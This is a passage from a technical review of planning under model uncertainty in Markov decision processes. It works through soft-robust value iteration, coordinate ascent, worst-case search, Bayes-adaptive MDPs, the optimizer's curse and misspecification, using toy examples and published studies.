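The update applies the soft-robust score to a single step. Because CVaR is a maximum over b, the update is a linear program in d, b and one shortfall variable per model. In the pest problem, this gives 106 variables for each state. For the machine whose survival probability is 0.5 or 0.9, with α = λ = 0.5, repeated updates raise the value of a running machine from 0 to 1, 1.54, 1.83 and 1.99, approaching 2.17.

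Soft-robust value iteration (SRVI) extends this to problems with too many states to list. It approximates the value function by a weighted sum of features, v(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a set of models from the posterior and average them to get the mean model.
2. Simulate the current policy under the mean model and record the states it visits.
3. Solve the linear program at each recorded state.
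4. Choose the weights w that best fit the results by least squares.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

To act in a state, the planner solves that state's linear program once more and uses the resulting d.

SRVI can beat the exact program, SR-MILP, because it can randomise. In the two-key example with α = 0.5, every stationary deterministic policy earns 1 under one model and 0 under the other, so SR-MILP achieves a static score of only 0.5 × (1 − λ). For any λ above 0, the SRVI update picks each key with probability 1/2, which returns 0.91 under both models. At λ = 0, however, SRVI rates every policy at 0.91, including always trying the same key, which has a true average return of 0.50.

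Corollary 5.3 bounds how much static score the planner loses by optimising ρR. Let π_S be the best policy for the static score and π_R the best policy for ρR. Then

ρS(π_S) − ρS(π_R) ≤ [ 2γ r_max ε₁ + ε₂ ]/(1 − γ).

Here ε₁ is the largest difference in occupancies between two models, as in Theorem 5.1, but taken over all policies. It appears twice because moving the average inside the return can make π_S look worse than it is and π_R look better than it is.

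The other term, ε₂, accounts for the loss from rectangularising the set. It should be the largest drop that one rectangular update causes at any state, starting from the values of the best dynamic policy. Lobo and colleagues print the subtraction in the opposite order, so their Lemma 5.2 fails in the example of the driver who can follow the sign or take the tunnel. At λ = 1 and α = 0.5, following the sign has a dynamic score of 0.5, but optimising the rectangular objective selects the tunnel, which scores 0.3. The printed formula gives ε₂ = 0, which would rule out any loss, while the corrected order gives 0.5, because the update lowers the value of being at pass A from 0.5 to 0.

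Even the corrected bound is rarely informative. For the machine with survival probability 0.5 or 0.9, the bound is about 124, but the true loss is zero because there is only one policy. The corollary also assumes that the planner finds π_R exactly, so its bound leaves out the error added by SRVI's least-squares fit.

In experiments on the pest problem, the policy for the mean model had the highest average return but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. Both soft-robust algorithms gave better combinations of average and tail returns than two earlier methods based on the percentile criterion. In a simulator of cancer treatment, SRVI with a suitable λ had better average and tail returns than two deep-learning methods, one that optimises only the mean and one that optimises only the worst case. Raising λ improved the tail on the 100 models used for planning, but did not consistently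 improve it on 50 new models drawn from the same posterior.

### Coordinate ascent over several models

Su and Petrik (2023), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, keep the static average as the objective and settle for improving a policy step by step. They consider a finite horizon and policies that may depend on the date. For the current policy, let b_m(s, t) be the probability that model m is the true one and the system is in state s at date t. Let q_m(s, a, t) be the expected reward from then on if the planner takes action a and model m is true. The rate at which the average return changes with the probability of choosing a at s and t is

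Σ_m b_m(s, t) q_m(s, a, t).

If the rest of the policy is fixed, the best action at each state and date therefore maximises this sum.

Coordinate ascent updates the policy one date at a time. Each update changes the weights b at later dates and the values q at earlier ones, and recomputing all of them every time is slow. Updating the dates in backward order, starting from the last, avoids most of this recomputation. The weights at date t depend only on earlier decisions, which the sweep has not yet changed, so a single forward pass can compute all the weights before the sweep begins. The values at date t depend only on later decisions, which the sweep has already updated. Each sweep takes about as much computation as solving every model once, and no update can lower the average return.

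In the two-key example, suppose the initial policy is to always try the first key. If the robot is still at the door on the second date, the first key must be wrong, so all the weight at that date is on the second model. The sweep keeps the first key on the first date and switches to the second key from the second date onwards. One sweep raises the return from 0.50 to 0.95, the best possible. In harder problems, coordinate ascent can stop at a policy that can be improved only by changing its actions at several dates at once.

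### Incremental worst-case search

Zouitine and colleagues aim at the worst case over fixed models. Their method, incremental worst-case search (IWOCS), keeps a growing list of bad models:

1. Solve the MDP for an initial model, which gives the value Q(s, a) of each action when the planner acts optimally afterwards.
2. Give each action the lowest of its values across the models on the list, and let the candidate policy choose the action with the highest result.
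3. Search the ambiguity set for the model under which the candidate does worst.
4. Stop if the candidate's return under that model matches the value from step 2. Otherwise add the model to the list, solve its MDP and return to step 2.

Robust value iteration finds a worst-case row of transition probabilities for every state and action in every pass. IWOCS searches for a worst model only once per round and otherwise solves ordinary MDPs, for which it can use any standard algorithm. In a small grid world with unknown wind strength, IWOCS found the worst model after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration.

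The values in step 2 can only fall as the list grows, so they converge, but not necessarily to the robust value. In the two-key example, trying the right key is worth 1 and trying the wrong one is worth 0.9, because an optimal policy for a known model would use the right key next. Once both models are on the list, each key's lowest value is 0.9. This value assumes that the robot will know the model after one step, but the candidate policy picks one key and keeps picking it, which returns 0 if that key is wrong. The search then finds a model that is already on the list, so nothing changes.

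Zouitine and colleagues assume a rectangular set for which max and min can be exchanged, which excludes this example. Their main benchmarks, 11 tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, also violate this assumption, because each unknown parameter (a friction coefficient, the robot's mass and sometimes a third) affects every state.

The scores are worst-case returns on a scale where 0 is a policy trained on the default model alone and 1 is M2TD3, a leading robust method that trains a policy against an adversary. All methods had the same budget of four or five million simulator steps, which IWOCS had to divide among its successive policies. IWOCS averaged 1.88. A variant that searched for the worst model on a grid averaged 2.04 and had the highest score on seven of the 11 tasks.

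Much of that advantage comes from two tasks with a one-legged hopping robot, where IWOCS scored 6.34 and 4.64. Without them, its average is 1.08, about the same as M2TD3's. On one task with a four-legged robot, it scored −0.27, worse than training on the default model. The deep-learning version switches to a policy trained on randomly chosen models in unfamiliar states, so the results do not isolate the effect of the worst-case search.

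### Adding a belief about the model to the state

The robot with two keys lacks a Bellman equation only because "at the door" is an incomplete description of its situation. Adding the probability that the first key is right completes it. More generally, let b be the planner's current distribution over models. The pair (s, b) is the state of a larger problem, a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose Bellman equation is

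v(s, b) = max over a of Σ_s′ P̄_b(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′, b′) ],

where P̄_b is the mean model under b, and b′ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken account of the move to s′. The solution maximises the static average over all policies with memory.

This fixes the recursion for the machine whose survival probability is uniformly distributed. A new machine is worth 2.56, and one that has survived a period is worth 3.46 because it is more likely to have a high survival probability. The recursion now holds, since 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 3.46 ≈ 2.56.

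The same idea works for the soft-robust objective when the planner has a finite list of models and may use memory and randomise. The objective is then a worst case over the weights in Ξ, and a minimax theorem lets the planner swap the max and the min, so the best score is the value of the Bayes-adaptive MDP for the least favourable initial belief in Ξ. In the two-key example with α = 0.5 and λ = 1, that belief gives each model probability 0.5. The best policy picks the first key at random and then tries the other, and its expected return is 0.95 under both models.

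The difficulty is the size of the new state space. With two models, the belief is a single number, and a planner can get a good approximation from a fine grid even though the exact problem is NP-hard. With ten models and steps of 0.01, the grid has about four trillion points for each original state. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on exploration, adds that the planner has to recompute the belief every time it encounters a new state. *VariBASed* (2026), which approximates such planning with neural networks, notes that tracking the belief is usually intractable too and requires a reasonable prior.

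Holding the belief fixed while planning takes less computation, and *EUBRL* describes this approach as simple yet effective. The planner solves the MDP for the current mean model, acts, updates the belief and solves again. In the two-key example, this is enough to earn 0.95 because a failed attempt shows which key to use next.

Planning with a fixed belief is not enough when the planner has to give something up to learn. Suppose the wrong key breaks in the lock and ends the task, but the robot can spend a period inspecting the lock to find out which key fits. Inspecting first returns 0.9, and trying a key at once returns 0.5. A planner that holds its belief fixed does not account for what the inspection would reveal, so it values inspecting first at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and tries a key at once.

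*Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* also holds the posterior fixed during planning, but replaces the average over models with a quantile:

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × (α-quantile of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)) }.

The equation has a stationary solution because it treats the model as drawn independently at each step, even though the true model is fixed. The planner avoids poorly understood actions when the quantile is low and tries them when it is high. The algorithm starts with low quantiles and raises them as data accumulate, especially for actions it has rarely tried. Its total expected shortfall from the optimal policy over T steps grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero. This guarantee requires that the planner can keep collecting data and changing the policy, so it does not apply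 to planning from a fixed log.

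## What the choice means for a deployed policy

Suppose an operator must choose between a sure payment of 3.0 and running a machine whose survival probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The machine's static average return is 3.54, and its dynamic average return, which is its return under the mean model, is 2.70. A planner who uses the static average therefore runs the machine, while one who uses the mean model takes the payment. For the robot that earns 1 on leaving a room, the static average is 0.72 and the dynamic average is 0.81. If the alternative is a sure 0.75, the static planner takes the alternative and the mean-model planner runs the robot.

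If the unknown probability is fixed, the mean-model planner chooses wrongly in both cases, losing an average of 0.54 on the machine and 0.03 on the robot. Only the robot mistake can be noticed in use. A planner who accepts many robots, expecting 0.81 from each, can see that they earn 0.72 on average, but one who takes the 3.0 never runs the machine and so never learns what it would have earned. If the probability is redrawn at random every period, the static planner chooses wrongly, running a machine worth 2.70 and declining a robot worth 0.81.

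### The optimizer's curse

Post-decision surprise is the true return of the chosen policy minus the return that the planner expected from it:

ρ(π_D, P*) − ρ̂_D.

Here D is the data, P* is the true model, π_D is the policy the planner chose after seeing D, and ρ̂_D is the planner's estimate of that policy's return. A method suffers from the optimizer's curse if its surprise is negative on average. Smith and Winkler introduced the name in 2006.

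The curse can arise even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose two policies have the same true return, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The planner picks the policy with the higher estimate. That estimate is too high unless both are too low, which has probability 1/4, so it exceeds the true return by 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 on average. With ten such policies, the average excess is almost 1. Lobo and colleagues add that the inflated estimates lead the planner towards states where the model is most uncertain.

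By their Theorem 3.3, a planner who maximises the static average return has zero expected surprise. Given the data D, the expected true return of the chosen policy is E[ρ(π_D, P*) | D]. This is the policy's static average return under the posterior, which is the planner's estimate. The expected surprise is therefore zero for every D, and so also zero on average over D. If the planner instead uses the soft-robust score with λ above 0, the expected surprise is zero or positive, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and the estimate is therefore at most the posterior mean.

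The result requires a correct posterior, meaning that the true model is drawn from the prior and the data come from the true model. It also requires the planner to compute the objective exactly for the chosen policy. That policy need not be optimal, so a planner who uses an approximate method such as coordinate ascent still has zero expected surprise after evaluating the final policy exactly. A planner who picks a policy blindly and values it correctly also has zero expected surprise, so zero expected surprise is no evidence of a good choice. The surprise is zero only on average over possible systems, and an operator who expects 3.54 earns 1.82 if the machine is the bad one.

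By the same argument, the mean-model planner's expected surprise is the chosen policy's static average return minus its dynamic average return, averaged over the data. This difference can be positive or negative, as the machine and the robot show. Dynamic formulations do not suffer from the curse in every problem, although Lobo and colleagues write that they suffer from it.

Suppose the planner first watches another machine of the same type for one period, or another robot in the same room for one attempt. The table shows what each planner expects to earn and what it actually earns, averaged over the two possible observations. The "observed frequency" planner treats the frequency in the data as the true probability.

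| Planner's method | Machine or a sure 3.0: expects | earns | Robot or a sure 0.75: expects | earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static average | 3.72 | 3.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mean model | 3.10 | 3.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Observed frequency | 7.90 | 3.72 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

All three planners make the same decisions about the machine. They run it if the trial machine survived and take the money if it failed, so their surprises differ only because their estimates differ. After one survival in one trial, the planner who relies on the observed frequency expects the machine never to break. With the robot, the mean-model planner also makes a worse decision. After the trial robot fails to get out, this planner still values the robot at 0.76 and accepts it, although the robot's average return is then 0.66.

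Lobo and colleagues tested the theorem on an MDP with five states and three actions, which has only 243 stationary deterministic policies, few enough to compare one by one. They drew the true model from a uniform Dirichlet prior and collected 100 transitions under a random policy, an average of fewer than seven for each state-action pair. Planning with the observed frequencies consistently led to a significant negative surprise on average. Planning with the mean model reduced the surprise slightly, and planning with the static average eliminated it. The test shows how large the curse can be when data are scarce. It doesn't show how the static average performs when the prior is wrong, because the planner used the same prior that generated the true model.

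### Pests, stock and chemotherapy

The larger case studies that Lobo and colleagues reported in 2021 are further from the theorem's conditions. In the pest-control problem, they observed 300 transitions in a single episode and drew 100 models from the resulting posterior. With α = 0.7 and λ = 0.5, they compared the SR-MILP policy with the mean-model policy and a policy built from Bayesian confidence regions. The mean-model policy risked losses above $5,000. The confidence-region policy was more robust but had a lower mean, and it still did not account for the fat tail of large losses.

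The same 100 models were used to compute the policies and to evaluate them. SR-MILP maximises the soft-robust score on exactly those models, so no other deterministic policy could have beaten it on that score. The comparison shows how far the other policies fall short on that score, but not how any policy would perform in a field. The simulated pests also follow a logistic growth law, in which growth slows as the population rises, while the fitted model assumes exponential growth. The posterior may therefore give little or no weight to models close to the true dynamics, and evaluating the policies on posterior samples cannot reveal this.

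A supplementary study models a retailer who can store 50 units and order up to 40 at a time. Customer demand follows a Poisson distribution with a true mean of 10, which the retailer must estimate from 50 transitions. This fixed mean affects every state, but SRVI plans as if each state had its own uncertainty. Raising λ improved tail performance and lowered average performance, as intended, on the 100 sampled demand models used for both training and testing.

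The cancer simulator is a harder test because policies are evaluated on models that were not used in training. Each month the planner decides whether to give chemotherapy, based on four numbers that describe the tumour. Lobo and colleagues fitted a posterior to 600 transitions from 20 simulated courses of treatment. According to the main text, they trained on 100 sampled models and tested on 50, but the appendix swaps these numbers. They attribute the irregular effect of λ on the test models to generalisation error. With CVaR at α = 0.9, the tail of the test set contains only five or ten models, depending on which count is correct, so some of the irregularity may be sampling noise.

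Theorem 3.3 assumes that the planner averages over the full posterior. A planner who instead optimises a policy over 100 sampled models fits it partly to the peculiarities of that sample, so the policy's score on those same models is biased towards optimism. This generalisation error is another form of the optimizer's curse. Evaluating the finished policy on newly drawn models removes this bias from the estimate but doesn't improve the policy.

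Evaluating a policy on new models also gives a simple guarantee. If the planner fixes the policy before drawing 100 models from a correct posterior, the true model is one more draw from the same distribution. The probability that the policy's true return is below its return under all 100 sampled models is therefore at most 1/101. This argument fails if the planner used those models to choose the policy.

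The cancer study cannot show whether the static or the dynamic reading is better for patients, because all three methods in it optimise a dynamic criterion. Yet Lobo and colleagues use cancer treatment as their example of why the static reading matters.

### One model per step or one per episode

A planner who trains a policy in simulation chooses the static reading by drawing one transition model per episode, or the dynamic reading by drawing a new one at every step. Domain randomisation, a common way to train robots in simulation, usually draws physical properties such as friction and mass once per episode, which matches the static reading.

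*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines one objective that draws a model at every step and another that keeps one model for the whole episode. The researchers note that the two are not interchangeable in general. They designed their method, PSPO, for the step-by-step objective and say that it also applies to the other, but they report no experiment that compares the two.

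PSPO learns from logged data without further access to the real system. It trains a pool of neural networks to predict the next state and uses ten of them at a time. Each network gets a weight proportional to

exp(−β × score),

where the score measures how far the network's predictions disagree with the current estimate of the value function. The method then improves the policy on simulated transitions from the weighted networks, with a penalty for straying from the behaviour in the log.

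These weights favour models that agree with the planner's own value estimates rather than with observed transitions, so they are not a posterior in the usual sense. Lin and colleagues show the danger with two models that start with equal weight, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth −1. If the initial value estimate is slightly positive, the optimistic model gains weight, which raises the estimate, which gives that model still more weight. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate settles at about 0.94, with 98% of the weight on the optimistic model, although no observation favoured it. If the two models are in fact equally likely, the average return is 0. Lin and colleagues prove that the process has a unique outcome when the feedback is weak enough, but have not established that their neural-network experiments meet this condition.

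The PSPO experiments used 18 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of logged data from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert policy.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| PSPO | 91.2 |
| PMDB | 88.2 |
| EPQ | 85.4 |
| RAMBO | 68.0 |

PSPO had the highest score on 13 datasets. EPQ learns without a dynamics model, while PMDB and RAMBO build caution into theirs, RAMBO by training against an adversarial model. The comparison with PMDB gives p ≈ 0.029 on a one-sided test, or about 0.06 on a two-sided test. PSPO also had higher returns than its competitors on a task of selling 100 units of a currency at a fluctuating exchange rate. Removing the weights lowered the benchmark scores by 2% to 68%, and removing the penalty for straying from the logged data lowered them by 5% to 79%. PSPO's performance therefore depends heavily on parts of the method that are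 separate from the choice of when to draw a model.

That choice may have made little difference on some of the datasets. The two objectives are the same when one model has all the weight, and for the simulated cheetah the weights were equivalent to 1.3 to 2.0 equally weighted models. For the one-legged hopper they were equivalent to 3.3 to 7.5, so comparing the two sampling rules would be more informative there.

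During training, predicted returns were consistently higher than actual returns. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that PSPO avoids excessive pessimism. The gap is also a negative post-decision surprise, though the policies still performed well. Drawing a model at each step may have contributed to the gap, as may errors in the networks and the selection of policies that exploit those errors. Training the same method with one model per episode would help separate these causes.

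### What protection costs when the model is nearly right

In 1987 the economist John Rust studied how a maintenance manager named Harold Zurcher decided when to replace the engines of a bus fleet. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) uses Rust's data to examine how strongly such a manager should guard against model error. Each month the manager either maintains a bus, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or replaces the engine at a fixed cost. The manager does not know how many miles the bus will cover in the next month. The paper uses 4,292 monthly readings from 37 buses and sets the costs above Rust's estimates so that mileage matters more to the decision.

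One study compared an ordinary policy, which treats the estimated probabilities as correct, with robust policies. Each robust policy's ambiguity set contains the distributions that a statistical test does not reject at confidence level ω, so a larger ω means a larger set. In the data, about 1.2% of months add more than 10,000 miles, and the worst case at ω = 0.95 raises that chance to 2.5%.

The robust policies replace engines later because, if buses accumulate miles faster, a new engine also wears out sooner and is a worse purchase. At 75,000 miles, the ordinary policy chooses maintenance with probability 25%, compared with 43% for the robust policy at ω = 0.95.

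When the buses followed the worst case for ω = 0.95, the ordinary policy did about 14% worse than forecast. Every policy earns less in harsher conditions, so this gap, called post-decision surprise, does not measure how much a robust policy would have saved. Blesch and Eisenhauer also compared the policies directly while varying the severity of the true conditions. The robust policy built for ω = 0.5 beat the ordinary one only when conditions were worse than the worst case for ω = 0.2, and the policy built for ω = 0.95 did so only when they were worse than the worst case for ω = 0.5. When the estimated model was nearly right, the ordinary policy earned more than either robust policy.

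They then asked which ω a manager should choose before seeing any data. They tried a grid of possible true distributions, drew 100 samples of 55 observations from each, and computed the average performance of each method. The answer depended on how they combined the results:

| Criterion | Best ω |
|---|---|
| Highest performance under the least favourable true distribution | 0.36 |
| Smallest maximum regret, the loss compared with knowing the truth | 0.1 |
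| Highest average performance, with all distributions equally likely | 0 |

Even a manager who cares only about the least favourable distribution should choose an ω far below the usual 0.95. A policy built for the worst model in its set can perform poorly under the others, and 55 observations are enough to rule out many bad models when those models are false.

The sets in this study may also be larger than necessary. Blesch and Eisenhauer use one mileage distribution for every state, but they size each state's set as if it had only its own 55 observations. If the distribution is shared, all 4,292 readings are evidence about it, and using them would make the radius of the set 78 times smaller and the largest deviation in the probabilities roughly nine times smaller. Letting the states vary separately probably adds little caution, because heavy use is bad at every mileage and the worst distributions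 are nearly the same throughout. Most of the avoidable caution comes from sizing the sets without the pooled evidence.

### When the deployed system differs from the model

A planner can compute a score correctly and still be wrong about the system. The true model may be outside the ambiguity set, the prior may weight the models wrongly, or a system that the planner assumes is fixed may change. The table shows what happens to four scores when an operator believes that a machine's survival probability is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal odds. The soft-robust score uses α = λ = 0.5.

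| Score | Value | True probability is 0.4 (return 1.56) | Four in five machines are bad (average 2.51) | Probability redrawn every period (average 2.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static average | 3.54 | too high | too high | too high |
| Mean model | 2.70 | too high | too high | correct |
| Static soft-robust | 2.68 | too high | too high | just met |
| Worst case | 1.82 | too high | met | met |

**A true model outside the set.** None of the scores guarantees anything here, but the shortfall is limited if the true model is close to one in the set. Let P be a model in the set, v its value function, and μ* the occupancy under the true model P*. If expected one-step rewards are the same under both models, the Bellman equations give

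ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π, P) = γ Σ_s μ*(s) Σ_s′ [P*_π(s, s′) − P_π(s, s′)] v(s′).

For the machine, with a true probability of 0.4 and a modelled one of 0.5, the true value minus the modelled value is 0.9 × 1.56 × (−0.1) × 1.82 ≈ −0.26, which matches 1.56 − 1.82. An error in the transition probabilities matters most in states that the system often visits and where the possible next states differ greatly in value. It has no effect where the next states are equally valuable.

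Giving more weight to unfavorable models helps only if some of them resemble the true dynamics. In the pest-control study, every sampled model assumes exponential growth, so no choice of λ can produce a model in which growth levels off. To account for that possibility, the planner needs a different model family or a set that also includes models outside the current family.

If the prior is wrong, the static average no longer matches the policy's average return. For example, if four in five machines are bad, an operator who turned down 3.0 for a machine valued at 3.54 earns 2.51 on average. A worst case over a fixed set does not depend on the prior, so it remains valid as long as the set contains the true model.

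The soft-robust criterion allows for a limited error in the weights. Its score is a lower bound on the average return whenever the correct weights are in Ξ, the set of weights that α and λ permit. In the example, the planner gives the bad machine a weight of 0.5, but the correct weight is 0.8. With α = 0.5, the largest weight Ξ permits for this machine is (1 + λ)/2, so λ must be at least 0.6 to cover the error. At λ = 0.6, the static score is exactly 2.51. The dynamic score gives the corresponding lower bound if the model is redrawn at random at every step from some distribution in Ξ.

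More data reduce the harm from a wrong prior without correcting the error in the odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data, so a planner who starts with odds four times too favourable to the good machine still has odds four times too favourable after any amount of data. The error stops mattering once the data make one of the models nearly certain. If the prior gave the true model zero probability, its probability stays zero whatever the data.

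If a system assumed to be fixed drifts after deployment, a stationary policy keeps its worst-case guarantee as long as the transition probabilities stay within a rectangular set, by Iyengar's lemma. This is a practical reason to use rectangular sets, even though they make policies more cautious. The bus policies have this protection because the sets in that study let the distribution vary over time as well as between states. If the set is not rectangular, the guarantee can fail, as it does for the driver with the two mountain passes.

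A policy with memory is more exposed to drift, but how much it loses depends on whether it keeps learning. In the two-button example with γ = 0.9, suppose the buttons swap with probability 0.1 between presses. A policy that always repeats what it learned from the first press earns 3.20, while one that follows the most recent press earns 3.90. Both earn 4.29 if the buttons never swap, so continued learning doesn't reduce the reward here. If outcomes were noisier, a planner who relied only on recent evidence would identify the right button less reliably, so protecting against drift would reduce the reward when the buttons don't swap.

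Failure records can help the operator tell these cases apart. If each machine keeps its own survival probability of 0.5 or 0.9, 30% of machines fail in the first period, but only 12% of those that have survived five periods fail in the sixth, because most of the survivors have the 0.9 probability. If the probability is redrawn at random every period, the failure rate stays at 30% at every age. If machines wear out, the failure rate rises with age. But lasting differences between machines lower the rate with age while gradual wear raises it, so a fleet with both can show a constant failure rate even though no machine's survival probability is redrawn at random.
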